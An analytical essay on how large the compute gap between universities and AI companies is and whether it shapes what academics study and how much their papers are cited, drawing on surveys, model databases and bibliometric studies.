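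He also argues that AI agents have made labour less scarce. He says work that once took a year of engineering and experiments now takes weeks or sometimes days. In one test, he asked his lab's agent to find a problem in bioinformatics, a field he knows little about, and work on it using a lab machine. In about two hours, the agent developed and tested what he calls the best heuristic method (a fast, approximate one) in the literature for that problem. It also found faults in the data researchers use to evaluate such methods. It didn't match the best overall results, which came from methods that use trained AI models and need more compute.

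Two hours is very little time for that much work, but Dettmers had told the agent to choose a problem on which progress would be fast and testing would need only the hardware he already had. The test shows that such problems exist and that a small lab can make progress on them. It can't show how many important problems are like that, because the instructions ruled out those that need more hardware. The adaptation problem applies here too, with an agent choosing the topic instead of a student.

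If AI agents replace a lot of research labour, they weaken the older argument that people are the main constraint. Respondents in 2022 wanted programmers and engineers, and agents now do some of the work those people would have done. But agents run on GPUs, so a lab that uses many agents will need more compute or a larger budget for paid models.

Other academics are much less hopeful. Besides Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley, Zhang describes Rahul Jain, a professor at the University of Southern California who worked on training small open models, which is similar to the work Dettmers recommends. Jain went on leave to Google DeepMind in March 2026. A single move is weak evidence, and pay or curiosity could explain it as easily as compute. But Zhang attributes the wider wave of departures to the enormous amounts of compute that leading research needs and most universities can't provide.

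Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubts that the shortages of compute, data and talent are separate. She said in an interview (Nuwer, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li*) that all three are rapidly concentrating in the private sector. She welcomes the technology that companies produce with them but doesn't think the trend is sustainable, because basic science trains people and lays the foundations for later inventions. If she is right, ranking the three shortages may matter less than it seems, because a shortage of compute can contribute to a shortage of talent, as when a professor leaves a university for a lab with more GPUs.

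Allen and Taufer fall between the two sides. They agree that academics have often responded to scarce resources with creative ideas that later worked at a larger scale. But they point out that few universities can build and run systems at the scale companies now do.

Much of the disagreement is about which questions are important. Someone with one GPU can test how a finished model behaves, or invent a faster way to run it. Compressing the model may alter its behaviour, so a careful researcher would check some results on the full model. Studying how training produced that behaviour is much harder. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 24-gigabyte GPU in Dettmers's example could train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than an eightieth of the size of the model it can run.

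## How large the gap is

One estimate, based on ordinary conference papers, is that companies have about five times as much computing hardware as universities. Another is that the largest company training run, the biggest project of a very large company, used hundreds of thousands of times more compute than a doctoral student could use in a month. The estimates can both be right because they cover different kinds of projects.

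### Who builds notable models

Besiroglu and colleagues studied who trains the most compute-intensive models. From a database of about 650 machine-learning models, they kept the "notable" ones, which had to beat the best previous result at some task, have historical importance, or rank among the most-cited tenth of machine-learning publications from their five-year period. They left out models that were in the database only because many people used them or because someone had deployed them in an important setting, since a company with millions of customers can meet those conditions much more easily than a university can.

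A large-scale model here is one whose training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs built around 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams with only industry researchers built about 81%. Academics also contribute through joint teams with industry, which have built about 20% of large-scale models since 2012.

The gap is largest for models that learn from raw text or images without human labels, which include today's language models. Companies alone built 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, and universities alone built one. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Although its developers had access to supercomputers at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's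 largest model.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%), teams that combined industry and academia built five, other organisations built two, and academia alone built one. Allen and Taufer point out that academia alone produced none in 2024. Most companies don't build notable models either, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42 of those in 2025.

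The 2025 figure of 1% is not directly comparable with the earlier 65% and 10%, because it covers all notable models and the earlier figures cover only the most compute-intensive quarter. A quarter of the 95 models counted in 2025 is about 24, so even if the one academic model was among the most compute-intensive, universities alone built at most about 4% of that group.

These shares are a poor guide to how much hardware universities have. Large training runs tend to set records, so a rule that counts record-breaking models favours whoever can pay for large runs. A small model built to show why a method works may never be listed. Citations also take years to build up, so new models probably qualify mostly through their results. A university's share can also fall while its output stays the same, if companies build more models. Stanford HAI warns that the list, which the research group Epoch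 AI compiles by hand, is not a census.

Many academics have also stopped trying to build models of this kind. A professor who spends the year testing other people's models adds nothing to that year's count, however many GPUs the lab has.

### Hardware in conference papers

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the peak speed of the hardware reported in NeurIPS 2021 papers, a measure that doesn't depend on whose model set a record. On average, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as fast as that of teams without them. Around 30% of the teams with industry authors had faster hardware than the best-equipped academic team, while some had about the same as academics.

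It is unclear how many papers this result is based on. The chart's caption gives 2,333, roughly the whole conference, but the description of the methods mentions a random sample of 519. Papers also differ in how much detail they include about hardware, and those with the most may not be typical.

Peak speed also doesn't account for how long the chips run. A university group that runs eight A100s for 30 days does six times as much computing as a company team that runs 40 for one day. If the company team runs its 40 chips for longer than the university group runs its eight, it uses more than five times as much compute.

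The comparison also puts mixed teams on the industry side. A paper by nine professors and one Google researcher counts as industry, even if all the experiments ran on a university cluster. If that was common, the gap between purely academic and purely industrial teams was wider than fivefold. But if the professors used Google's machines, some academics had access to much better hardware than the academic average suggests.

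The data are from 2021, before ChatGPT and the spending on chips that followed. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. A group with four A100s in 2022 would have needed the equivalent of about 144 by 2025 to keep its share of the total.

### What academics can use

The survey in *$100K or 100 Days* measures academic hardware more directly. In April 2024, 50 researchers from 35 institutions in several countries, about 60% of them doctoral students, described the GPUs they could use for an individual project. Asking about projects avoided counting a department's whole cluster as if one student had sole use of it.

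A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. The paper takes one to eight GPUs as the common range for academic hardware.

The type of GPU matters almost as much as the number. The three that respondents mentioned most often were quite different machines:

| GPU | Memory | Speed at 16-bit precision | Price in 2024 |
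|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (desktop) | 24 GB | 70 TFLOP/s | $1,300 |
| A6000 (workstation) | 48 GB | 150 TFLOP/s | $4,800 |
| A100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 310 TFLOP/s | $19,000 |

Four A100s are more than four times as fast as four RTX 3090s and have more than three times the memory. More survey respondents had access to data-centre chips than to either of the cheaper kinds, but only 10% could use H100s, the newest generation in the survey. That is about five people, so even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share among academics could easily be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

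The respondents weren't a random sample. The survey attracted people with complaints, and it may have missed researchers at small colleges who don't know anyone in the networks through which it spread.

Access to four GPUs can also be less useful than it sounds. One respondent said waits for GPUs could "sometimes be up to 2 to 3 days", and another found them much longer near conference deadlines. Some 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job across several machines. Without that ability, a university with 80 GPUs split evenly across ten machines could use only eight of them to train one model.

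The 85% of respondents with no budget for cloud computing (a figure Allen and Taufer also use) were not necessarily short of money. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy in 2024, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price doesn't include electricity and staff, but a university that expects to keep a machine busy has a good reason to own it.

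They used their GPUs for work that suited the hardware. Between 70% and 80% used them for jobs such as fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57% analysed existing models. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

The survey also found big differences between universities, which an average for academia would not show. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A respondent in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share a machine with 10,000 H100s.

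Newer spending figures support the same conclusion. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at American computing departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year, the growth came from the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. These figures cover all research spending, including salaries, so they can't be converted into numbers of GPUs, but a department whose budget has stayed flat will struggle to replace its 2022 hardware. For data on GPUs, Allen and Taufer's November 2026 essay still relies on the April 2024 survey.

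### A month on four GPUs

Suppose a student gets four A100s for a full 30 days, which would put them among the better-equipped respondents. Each chip peaks at 312 TFLOP/s, so the four together peak at 1,248. At 40% utilisation they perform about 499 trillion operations per second. Thirty days is 2.59 million seconds, and so:

4 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train, according to an estimate in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article. That is about 770,000 times the student's 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. The student would need to keep the four GPUs running for more than 60,000 years to do that many.

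The same division for the older models shows how quickly this happened:

| Model | Year | Estimated training FLOPs | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 165 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | over 60,000 years |

A student with this hardware could reproduce GPT-1 overnight and GPT-2 within a semester. For larger models, memory becomes a problem as well as time. Four A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to train a model with about 20 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. The student could train a larger one by moving data in and out of ordinary computer memory, but this would make training even slower.

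Most of the gap comes from the number of chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. That is 25,000 times as many as the student has. Each was a Blackwell chip, roughly eight times as fast as an A100 at the same precision. Together, the number and speed of the chips account for a factor of about 200,000. The rest could come from a run that lasted about four months instead of one, or from faster, less precise arithmetic. Replacing the student's chips with four of OpenAI's would reduce the ratio from about 770,000 to about 100,000.

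The compute figure for the largest run is an estimate, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their leading models or how long they took to train. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI calculates training compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the size of the model and its data. Where neither is possible, it may infer compute from the model's benchmark results. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that hardly matters for a ratio this large.

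The choice of company matters more. In an earlier list of findings from Epoch AI, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or about 390,000 times the student's month. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That is at most 77,000 times the student's month. One person replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only most of them. Even so, the statement suggests that a company can release very capable models with a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

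The ratio for GPT-6 Astra also depends on the student's hardware. It would rise to about 3.4 million with four RTX 3090s and fall to about 240,000 with four H100s. A project using all 10,000 of the Swiss H100s would need about eight years at the same utilisation to match GPT-6 Astra's compute. No real project would get them all for that long, because other researchers in the country need them too.

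These figures compare one month of computing with a training run that may have lasted several, but the length of the run explains only a small part of the difference. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reported that at the end of 2025 a single site could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is over 300,000 times what four A100s can do in a month. Lee expected the record for a single site to more than double by the end of 2026.

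### Why some studies find little difference

Despite these ratios, the Georgetown survey found no significant difference in GPU-hours between academia and industry, and a later study of foundation-model papers found no strong link between sector and compute. This is probably because a small number of industry projects use most of the compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry teams at NeurIPS had, on average, five times as many GPUs as academic teams, and that about 30% of teams with industry authors had better hardware than any academic team. An average gap this large can exist even if the median, the number for the team in the middle, is the same in both sectors. In an invented example, ten academic teams have four GPUs each, seven of ten industry teams also have four, and the other three have 57 each. The industry average is then about 20 GPUs, five times the academic average,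 but the median is four in both sectors. Besiroglu and colleagues compared averages, so the real medians might not be this close.

In this example, the typical industry researcher has no more GPUs than the typical professor, but only industry researchers could run a 50-GPU experiment. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on whether the comparison is of typical access or of the ability to run large experiments.

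Surveys are especially likely to miss the largest projects because so few exist. If one industry project in a thousand were a huge training run, a random sample of 120 industry researchers, about the number in the Georgetown survey, would miss all of those projects nearly nine times out of ten. Even when a survey reaches someone who worked on such a run, many statistical methods are designed to limit the influence of one extreme answer. That is sensible for describing ordinary researchers, but it leaves out most of the compute.

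The comparison with GPT-6 Astra has the opposite weakness, because the ratio of 770,000 greatly overstates the difference between a student's resources and those of an individual engineer. A doctoral project may have one or two people, while a flagship model takes a large part of a company, and an engineer at OpenAI doesn't get 100,000 GPUs for a personal experiment. The ratio does show that no student could repeat the training run. Measuring the difference between individuals would require knowing how much compute companies allot to each researcher.

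Studies based on published papers also miss much of industry's research, because companies don't publish it. A team that spends six months on a thousand GPUs and keeps its results secret won't appear in conference data. If companies are more likely to keep expensive work secret, the compute gap will look smaller in published papers than it is.

Estimates for individual models also miss much of the compute that companies use. Epoch AI's list includes only announced models, and its compute figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* shows that final-run figures can be misleading. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, because its spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion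 in 2025.

At $3 an hour, $9 billion would rent about 340,000 H100s for a year. It is also about 200 times what an American computing department at the 90th percentile spends on all its research, including salaries. This comparison covers whole organisations on both sides and includes experiments that OpenAI never published, but it is rough. A company may pay much less than $3 an hour, and a department's budget leaves out computers that other parts of the university or the government pay for.

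Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives more direct figures on companies, estimating how much compute five of the largest AI developers use for research, training and running models. A similar estimate for universities would require counting the chips in department clusters, desktop computers and shared national machines, and working out how many hours each was in use.

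## Whether the gap changes what academics study

If a lack of hardware keeps academics from studying some topics, they should write a smaller share of the papers on compute-intensive topics than on other topics. Several studies have found this pattern, but it could have other causes. Academics may prefer topics where they don't have to compete with companies. Companies may also choose a topic for commercial reasons and then spend heavily on it, which would raise the topic's compute use.

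### Compute words in 1.2 million papers

Besiroglu and colleagues examined whether compute use is related to academic authorship in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, using about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. Few papers report their compute, so the researchers counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy use, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". They then compared how often these words appeared in each subfield with the share of its papers written only by academics.

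A 10% rise in the frequency of compute-related words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. For a topic where that share is 80%, the expected share would be about 78.6% if compute-related words became 10% more common, and about 70% if they doubled. The link was stronger in language research, with falls of 2.18% for machine translation, 2.43% for natural language processing and 2.76% for language modelling.

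Besiroglu and colleagues built the word list from abstracts of papers about models that needed at least 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, picking out common words that they associated with large-scale computing. Some of these words are ambiguous. "Memory", "size" and "days" can appear in papers that needed almost no compute, and "expensive" may describe an experiment that a team avoided. A paper about making training cheaper could easily contain more of these words than one whose authors used a thousand GPUs but didn't mention them in the abstract.

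A more serious problem is that the list includes company product names, such as "GPT", "TPU" (Google's own AI chip) and "Megatron" (Nvidia's system for training large language models). Companies are more likely to write about their own products, so these words could create a link between compute and industry even if both sectors used the same hardware. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the link remained after reasonable changes to the list, so a few badly chosen words probably didn't create it.

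The academic-only share of papers on a topic can also fall because companies are writing more, even if academics haven't left the topic. If academics keep writing 100 papers while teams with company authors go from 25 to 50, the share falls from 80% to 67%. The share would also fall if professors took on company co-authors for work they were already doing. Between 2012 and 2021, compute words became more common by an average of 17.8% in academic abstracts and 33.0% in industry abstracts. Academics seem to have joined the move towards larger experiments, but more slowly.

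### From building models to studying them

The difference is clearest in research on training large models. In 2022, universities working alone built only one of the 23 models at the billion-parameter scale. Besiroglu and colleagues compared leading papers on language processing and found that those from industry often dealt with splitting training across many chips, saving memory or keeping a long run stable, while those from academia rarely covered these subjects. These problems arise mostly in training very large models, so researchers who never train one have little chance to study them.

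Academics can still study a large model that someone else has trained. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download, and research on it came to be called "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues searched the NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2022 for BERT and two of its variants. They counted papers that adapted BERT or investigated how it worked, but not those that only compared a new model with it. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or around 3% of the conference's papers.

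We would expect this growth if academics had stopped building language models and started studying those of companies. But the count includes papers by company researchers, and almost any useful new model attracts more papers in its first few years. The count also can't show what academics would have studied if they had been able to train their own BERT.

More recent figures suggest that academics have moved into foundation model research in large numbers. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, such work grew from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024, and about three quarters of these foundation model papers had a senior author at a university. Only 13% dealt with pre-training, the one stage that used significantly more GPUs than the others. Nearly half were about running finished models, and most of the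 rest were about fine-tuning or other later training. Researchers can therefore work on foundation models without pre-training them, though these percentages cover both sectors and so don't show whether academics avoid pre-training more than companies do.

### The 2012 ImageNet result as a shock

None of these figures shows what academic research would have looked like if AI had not come to need so much compute. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to estimate this by treating AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as a natural experiment. AlexNet was a neural network trained on GPUs when most AI researchers still used ordinary processors, and the method surprised even the contest's organiser. GPUs soon became important in AI but mattered much less in other parts of computer science, such as software engineering. Since few people had seen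 this coming, Ahmed and Wahed argue that later changes in who published at AI conferences can be attributed to the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of these conferences were about AI and 47 were not. For each group of institutions, such as the universities ranked 201 to 300 in the world, they wanted to know how many AI papers it would have published without the deep learning boom. No single conference outside AI is a good enough stand-in, so they used a method called generalised synthetic control, which builds a comparison from many conferences:

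1. They counted the papers at each conference each year that had at least one author from the group.
2. They used the 47 non-AI conferences to find patterns that conferences shared over time, such as a gradual rise in papers from the group.
3. They used the years before 2012 to estimate how closely each AI conference had followed each pattern.
4. They extended those patterns beyond 2012 to predict the group's papers at each AI conference, and subtracted the prediction from the real number.

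If the method predicts 40 papers for a conference and the group publishes 26, the estimated effect is −14. Ahmed and Wahed averaged these differences over the ten AI conferences and all years from 2012, and adjusted for the total number of papers at each conference.

By this estimate, 46 large technology firms published about 44 more papers per AI conference per year than they would have otherwise. The results for universities depended heavily on their rank. The table gives the estimated change in papers per conference per year under four versions of the calculation, with "n.s." meaning not statistically significant.

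| University rank | Main estimate | Using the 2011 ranking | Using the US News ranking | Splitting credit among authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | +40 | +37 | +19 | +18 |
| 51–100 | +4 (n.s.) | −6 (n.s.) | +6 | −6 |
| 101–200 | 0 (n.s.) | −5 (n.s.) | −7 (n.s.) | −6 |
| 201–300 | −14 | −14 | −15 | −12 |
| 301–500 | −6 | −6 | −4 (n.s.) | −7 |

The loss for universities ranked 201 to 300 is the steadiest result, although one passage of the paper gives it as 8 instead of 14. The 2011 ranking is a useful check because the main estimate uses the 2018 ranking, which the boom itself could have changed.

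The last column corrects for double counting by splitting credit for joint papers. In the other versions, a paper by one Stanford author and one Google author counts fully for both. With split credit, the gain for the top 50 universities falls by more than half, and every lower-ranked group loses papers. The five university groups together lose about 13 papers per conference per year, while companies gain about 26. Part of the top 50's apparent gain therefore came from working with companies. Their joint papers with companies rose by about 26 per conference per year, compared with four for universities ranked 301 to 500.

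Ahmed and Wahed also checked whether the method finds effects where there should be none. They replaced the AI conferences with software engineering ones and, in a separate test, moved the date of the shock to 2009. Neither test showed an effect. That makes a flaw in the method less likely, but the paper presents both results for technology firms, not for the universities that lost ground.

### What else changed after 2012

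The estimates include all the effects of deep learning on AI conferences, and compute was only part of them. Companies also competed for the few people who understood the new methods. Ahmed and Wahed cite a finding that large firms hired 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and note that firms bought dozens of startups mainly for their staff. Experience was especially valuable because nobody fully understood why deep learning worked, which made it hard to learn from papers. Companies also had large private datasets. A university ranked 250th could have lost ground for any of these reasons, even if it had plenty of GPUs.

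The boom may also have affected the conferences used for comparison. If companies moved researchers from other fields into AI, they would have published fewer papers at those conferences. The method would then predict too few AI papers for them and overstate their gain, a risk that Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge. If lower-ranked universities responded to tougher competition in AI by sending more papers to the comparison conferences, the method would predict too many AI papers for them and overstate their loss.

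To isolate the role of compute, Ahmed and Wahed ran another regression using OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used by the best-known models. As this figure rose, companies published more AI papers and universities ranked 101 to 500 fell behind. But the figure has only one value per year for the whole field, and the regression doesn't include how many GPUs any university had. Anything else that grew quickly after 2012, such as salaries for AI researchers, could therefore produce a similar result.

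These results cover who published at AI conferences. To compare what they studied, Ahmed and Wahed analysed abstracts from 2012 to 2018 at AAAI, one of the ten AI conferences. They scored words by how often each group used them, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere. Technology firms scored highest on deep learning terms. Universities ranked 301 to 500 placed more emphasis on "computational cost" and on older methods that need less computing power, such as support vector machines.

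A shortage of GPUs would explain this, but so would a shortage of staff trained in deep learning. The result also points to a weakness in the other word count. Besiroglu and colleagues' list includes "computational" and "costs", so a paper from a poorly equipped university that raises concerns about computational costs would be counted as compute-intensive. That error would tend to make the link between compute and industry look weaker, while the product names on the list would make it look stronger.

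### Whether AI research has become narrower

Another concern is that the whole field has converged on the methods companies prefer. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints and used software to sort their vocabulary into more than 500 topics. They measured diversity in several ways, including how evenly papers were spread across topics and how different those topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Deep learning seems to have broadened the field at first, as people tried it on new problems.

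When Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and making GPUs run faster, while academics did relatively more on medical imaging, epidemics, law and ethics. The difference was less clear between individual organisations, where companies were significantly narrower in only five of 18 versions of the analysis after adjusting for how much each organisation published.

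MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single organisations have wide margins of error. These universities are richer than most and work closely with companies. If they are typical, giving other universities more GPUs could make academic research more like industry research rather than more varied. Klinger and colleagues also note that variety isn't always a good sign, since some academics may use unfashionable methods only because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones.

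Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 papers with public code in four areas of AI. Academic papers covered a wider range of topics in all four, even after Houssard adjusted for their greater number. Papers by academics and company researchers together resembled those by companies alone. This could mean that company partners change what academics study, but companies may also choose partners who already work on the topics they want. Comparing the same professors' work before and after their first paper with a company would help distinguish these explanations.

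Mixed teams may be too rare to change the whole field. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academics and companies wrote AI preprints together less often than expected between 2021 and early 2025. It did not establish whether their research topics are also diverging.

In language research, at least, academic and industry papers have become more alike in content. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, extracted the names of methods, tools, datasets and performance measures from 17,783 papers published at three leading conferences between 2000 and 2022. They compared how often each name appeared in academic and industry papers each year. The similarity grew gradually, and fastest after 2018, when models such as BERT spread.

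This is compatible with Houssard's result, because people can use the same tools for different purposes. One team might use BERT to analyse medical records and another to choose advertisements. Academics may have kept their wider range of topics while adopting methods that companies developed.

Figures for whole disciplines also suggest that computing is unusual. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the range of topics in physics and mathematics didn't change after 2022, while computer science was converging on deep learning and generative AI. Health research also appeared to narrow sharply at first, but much of that narrowing disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because many papers were similar only in format. Other studies that measure topics by counting words could have the same flaw.

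### Telling the explanations apart

Many academics lack the hardware to pre-train large models. Academic and industry research also differ more broadly in topic, but academic preferences and company interest could matter just as much there as a lack of compute. No existing study separates these effects.

The most relevant recent evidence is *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), which examined 104,226 papers from many sciences that cited a foundation model. It recorded whether each paper's authors had modified the model, used it unchanged or only mentioned it. Authors who acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to have modified a model. Authors who acknowledged cloud credits from companies were not more likely to have done so, and they relied more on closed models that outsiders can't download. Modification was also more common in papers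 with a company co-author, mainly in computer science.

This could mean that hardware lets academics do more ambitious work, or that groups already planning to modify a model are more likely to apply for supercomputer time. Trišović and Sivaloganathan present the results only as associations. They also cite earlier work which found that researchers' social connections explained who adopted AI better than access to compute did.

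Giving GPUs to randomly chosen groups would remove this problem, and the results could also help to show whether academics avoid a topic only because they can't run the experiments, or choose not to work on it because companies are too far ahead. In the first case, they should take up the topic once they have enough GPUs. In the second, a modest number of GPUs won't change their minds, since companies will still have far more, and academics might return only when companies lose interest.

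In machine translation, company interest clearly came before the growth in compute. Zhao and colleagues note that IBM published an influential statistical translation model in 1993 and that Google launched its translation service in 2006, years before deep learning became the dominant approach. Besiroglu and colleagues found an especially strong link between compute words and a low academic share in machine translation, among other topics. Companies may have been prominent there because translation was useful to them, and compute may have become important later. Dating the rise of company papers and of compute words in each of the 25 subfields would show how common that sequence is.

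The release of BERT offers another possible test, because it gave people who couldn't have trained a large language model access to one without giving them more GPUs. If cost had been keeping academics out, the number of academic papers on language models should have risen faster after 2018 than the number on topics where no such model appeared. Counting academic papers would be better than measuring academics' share of all papers, because BERT also attracted companies. Zhao and colleagues found that academic and industry papers converged fastest after 2018, which fits this prediction, but academics who had never wanted to train a model would also have started using BERT once it was free.

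## Whether papers that use more compute have more influence

A shortage of compute could also reduce academics' influence, if other researchers focus mostly on work done on large clusters. Papers that report more hardware tend to receive more citations, but the difference is small, and hardware explains almost none of the variation between papers. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from American supercomputers used by many sciences. Researchers there who got more computing time wrote more papers on less popular topics, and those papers received fewer citations.

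### What authors disclose about their GPUs

Comparing compute with influence requires knowing what hardware each paper used, which most authors don't report. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Yuexing Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, of which 5,889 were about foundation models. They used a language model to search the papers for GPU details, and it found the number of GPUs in about 17% of them and the type in about 24%.

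The language model missed some of what the papers disclosed. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, and two researchers read the same papers. The researchers found the number of GPUs in 172 papers, while the language model found it in 116. If the model missed a third of the disclosures across all the papers, about a quarter of them gave the number of GPUs.

Published GPU counts are also often too low. Hao and colleagues compared the published count with what the author told them for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15% the author had used fewer. Some authors had left out GPUs that ran experiments they later dropped. Others had worked on several clusters and reported only the one that ran most of the experiments.

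The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number a typical academic could use in 2024. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters. Citations were also skewed, though less so, with a median of 8 and a mean of 40.

Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations. The correlation was stronger when they measured hardware in TFLOP/s, which accounts for speed as well as number. Faster chips may allow better experiments, but the organisations that can buy the newest chips also tend to be rich and well known. The researchers describe no adjustment for topic or reputation, so their results can't separate these explanations. They also counted citations in March 2025, when papers from the last conferences of 2024 were only a few months old.

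Hao and colleagues also compared accepted papers with just over 600 papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. The rejected papers had used less hardware on average and had fewer authors, but the two distributions were very similar. Even the difference in averages may be overstated, because the researchers removed rejected papers that another of the eight conferences later accepted. The remaining papers were probably weaker than ICLR's typical rejection.

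This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers demand large experiments, at least for papers that people thought worth submitting. It may not hold at other conferences, since ICLR was the only one of the eight to publish its rejections, and conferences give reviewers different instructions. COLM, a newer conference on language models, asks reviewers to remember that most researchers don't have access to large-scale compute, while ICLR's guide doesn't mention this.

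### Hardware and citations in language research

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, made a more careful comparison. They examined 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they calculated the capability of its hardware:

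capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

If a paper described several setups, only the most capable one counted. For example, if a team used eight A100s (8 × 312 = 2,496 TFLOP/s) for one experiment and two H100s (about 2,000 TFLOP/s) for another, the paper's capability is 2,496 TFLOP/s. The formula measures peak speed, so it ignores how long the chips ran.

Chen and colleagues could calculate capability for 5,360 papers, or 38.5% of the total. The median rose from 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the capability of four A100s.

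In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by hardware capability had 84% to 90% of the reported capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the conference awards. On average, a paper in the top fifth therefore had 21 to 36 times as much hardware capability as a paper outside it, and 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. Chen and colleagues ranked papers by hardware, so the top fifth necessarily had the largest share of hardware that any fifth could have. If they had ranked papers by citations, citations would have looked concentrated too. The overlap between the papers with the most hardware and the most-cited papers is more informative. Of the papers in the top fifth for hardware, 14.5% were also among the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the other papers. Roughly 70% of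 the most-cited papers were therefore outside the top fifth for hardware.

These figures don't adjust for topic or team size, so Chen and colleagues also ran regressions on 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, which had had time to gather citations. Their main outcome was the citation percentile, which ranks a paper from 0 to 100 by citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. They adjusted for conference and year, topic, number of authors and number of organisations. The award row in the table uses a larger sample that runs to 2025, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

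| Outcome | Ten times the capability | Twice the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile | +3.5 points | +1.1 points |
| Citation percentile, using OpenAlex's fields | +1.3 points (n.s.) | +0.4 points (n.s.) |
| Citations, in a model closer to the typical paper | +19% | +5% |
| Citations, in a model of the average | +61% | +15% |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | +3.8 points | +1.2 points |
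| Chance of an award | +0.9 points (n.s.) | +0.3 points (n.s.) |

The regression uses the logarithm of capability, so each tenfold rise goes with the same gain of 3.52 points. To find the gain for a smaller rise, multiply 3.52 by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. For a group that goes from four GPUs to eight of the same type, this gives:

3.52 × log₁₀(8 ÷ 4) = 3.52 × 0.301 ≈ 1.06 points

With twice the compute, a paper in the middle of its field would move from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The 95% range for the gain associated with ten times the compute is 1.3 to 5.8 points, so the gain for a doubling could be from 0.4 to 1.7 points. An increase from four GPUs to 400 would be associated with a gain of about seven points.

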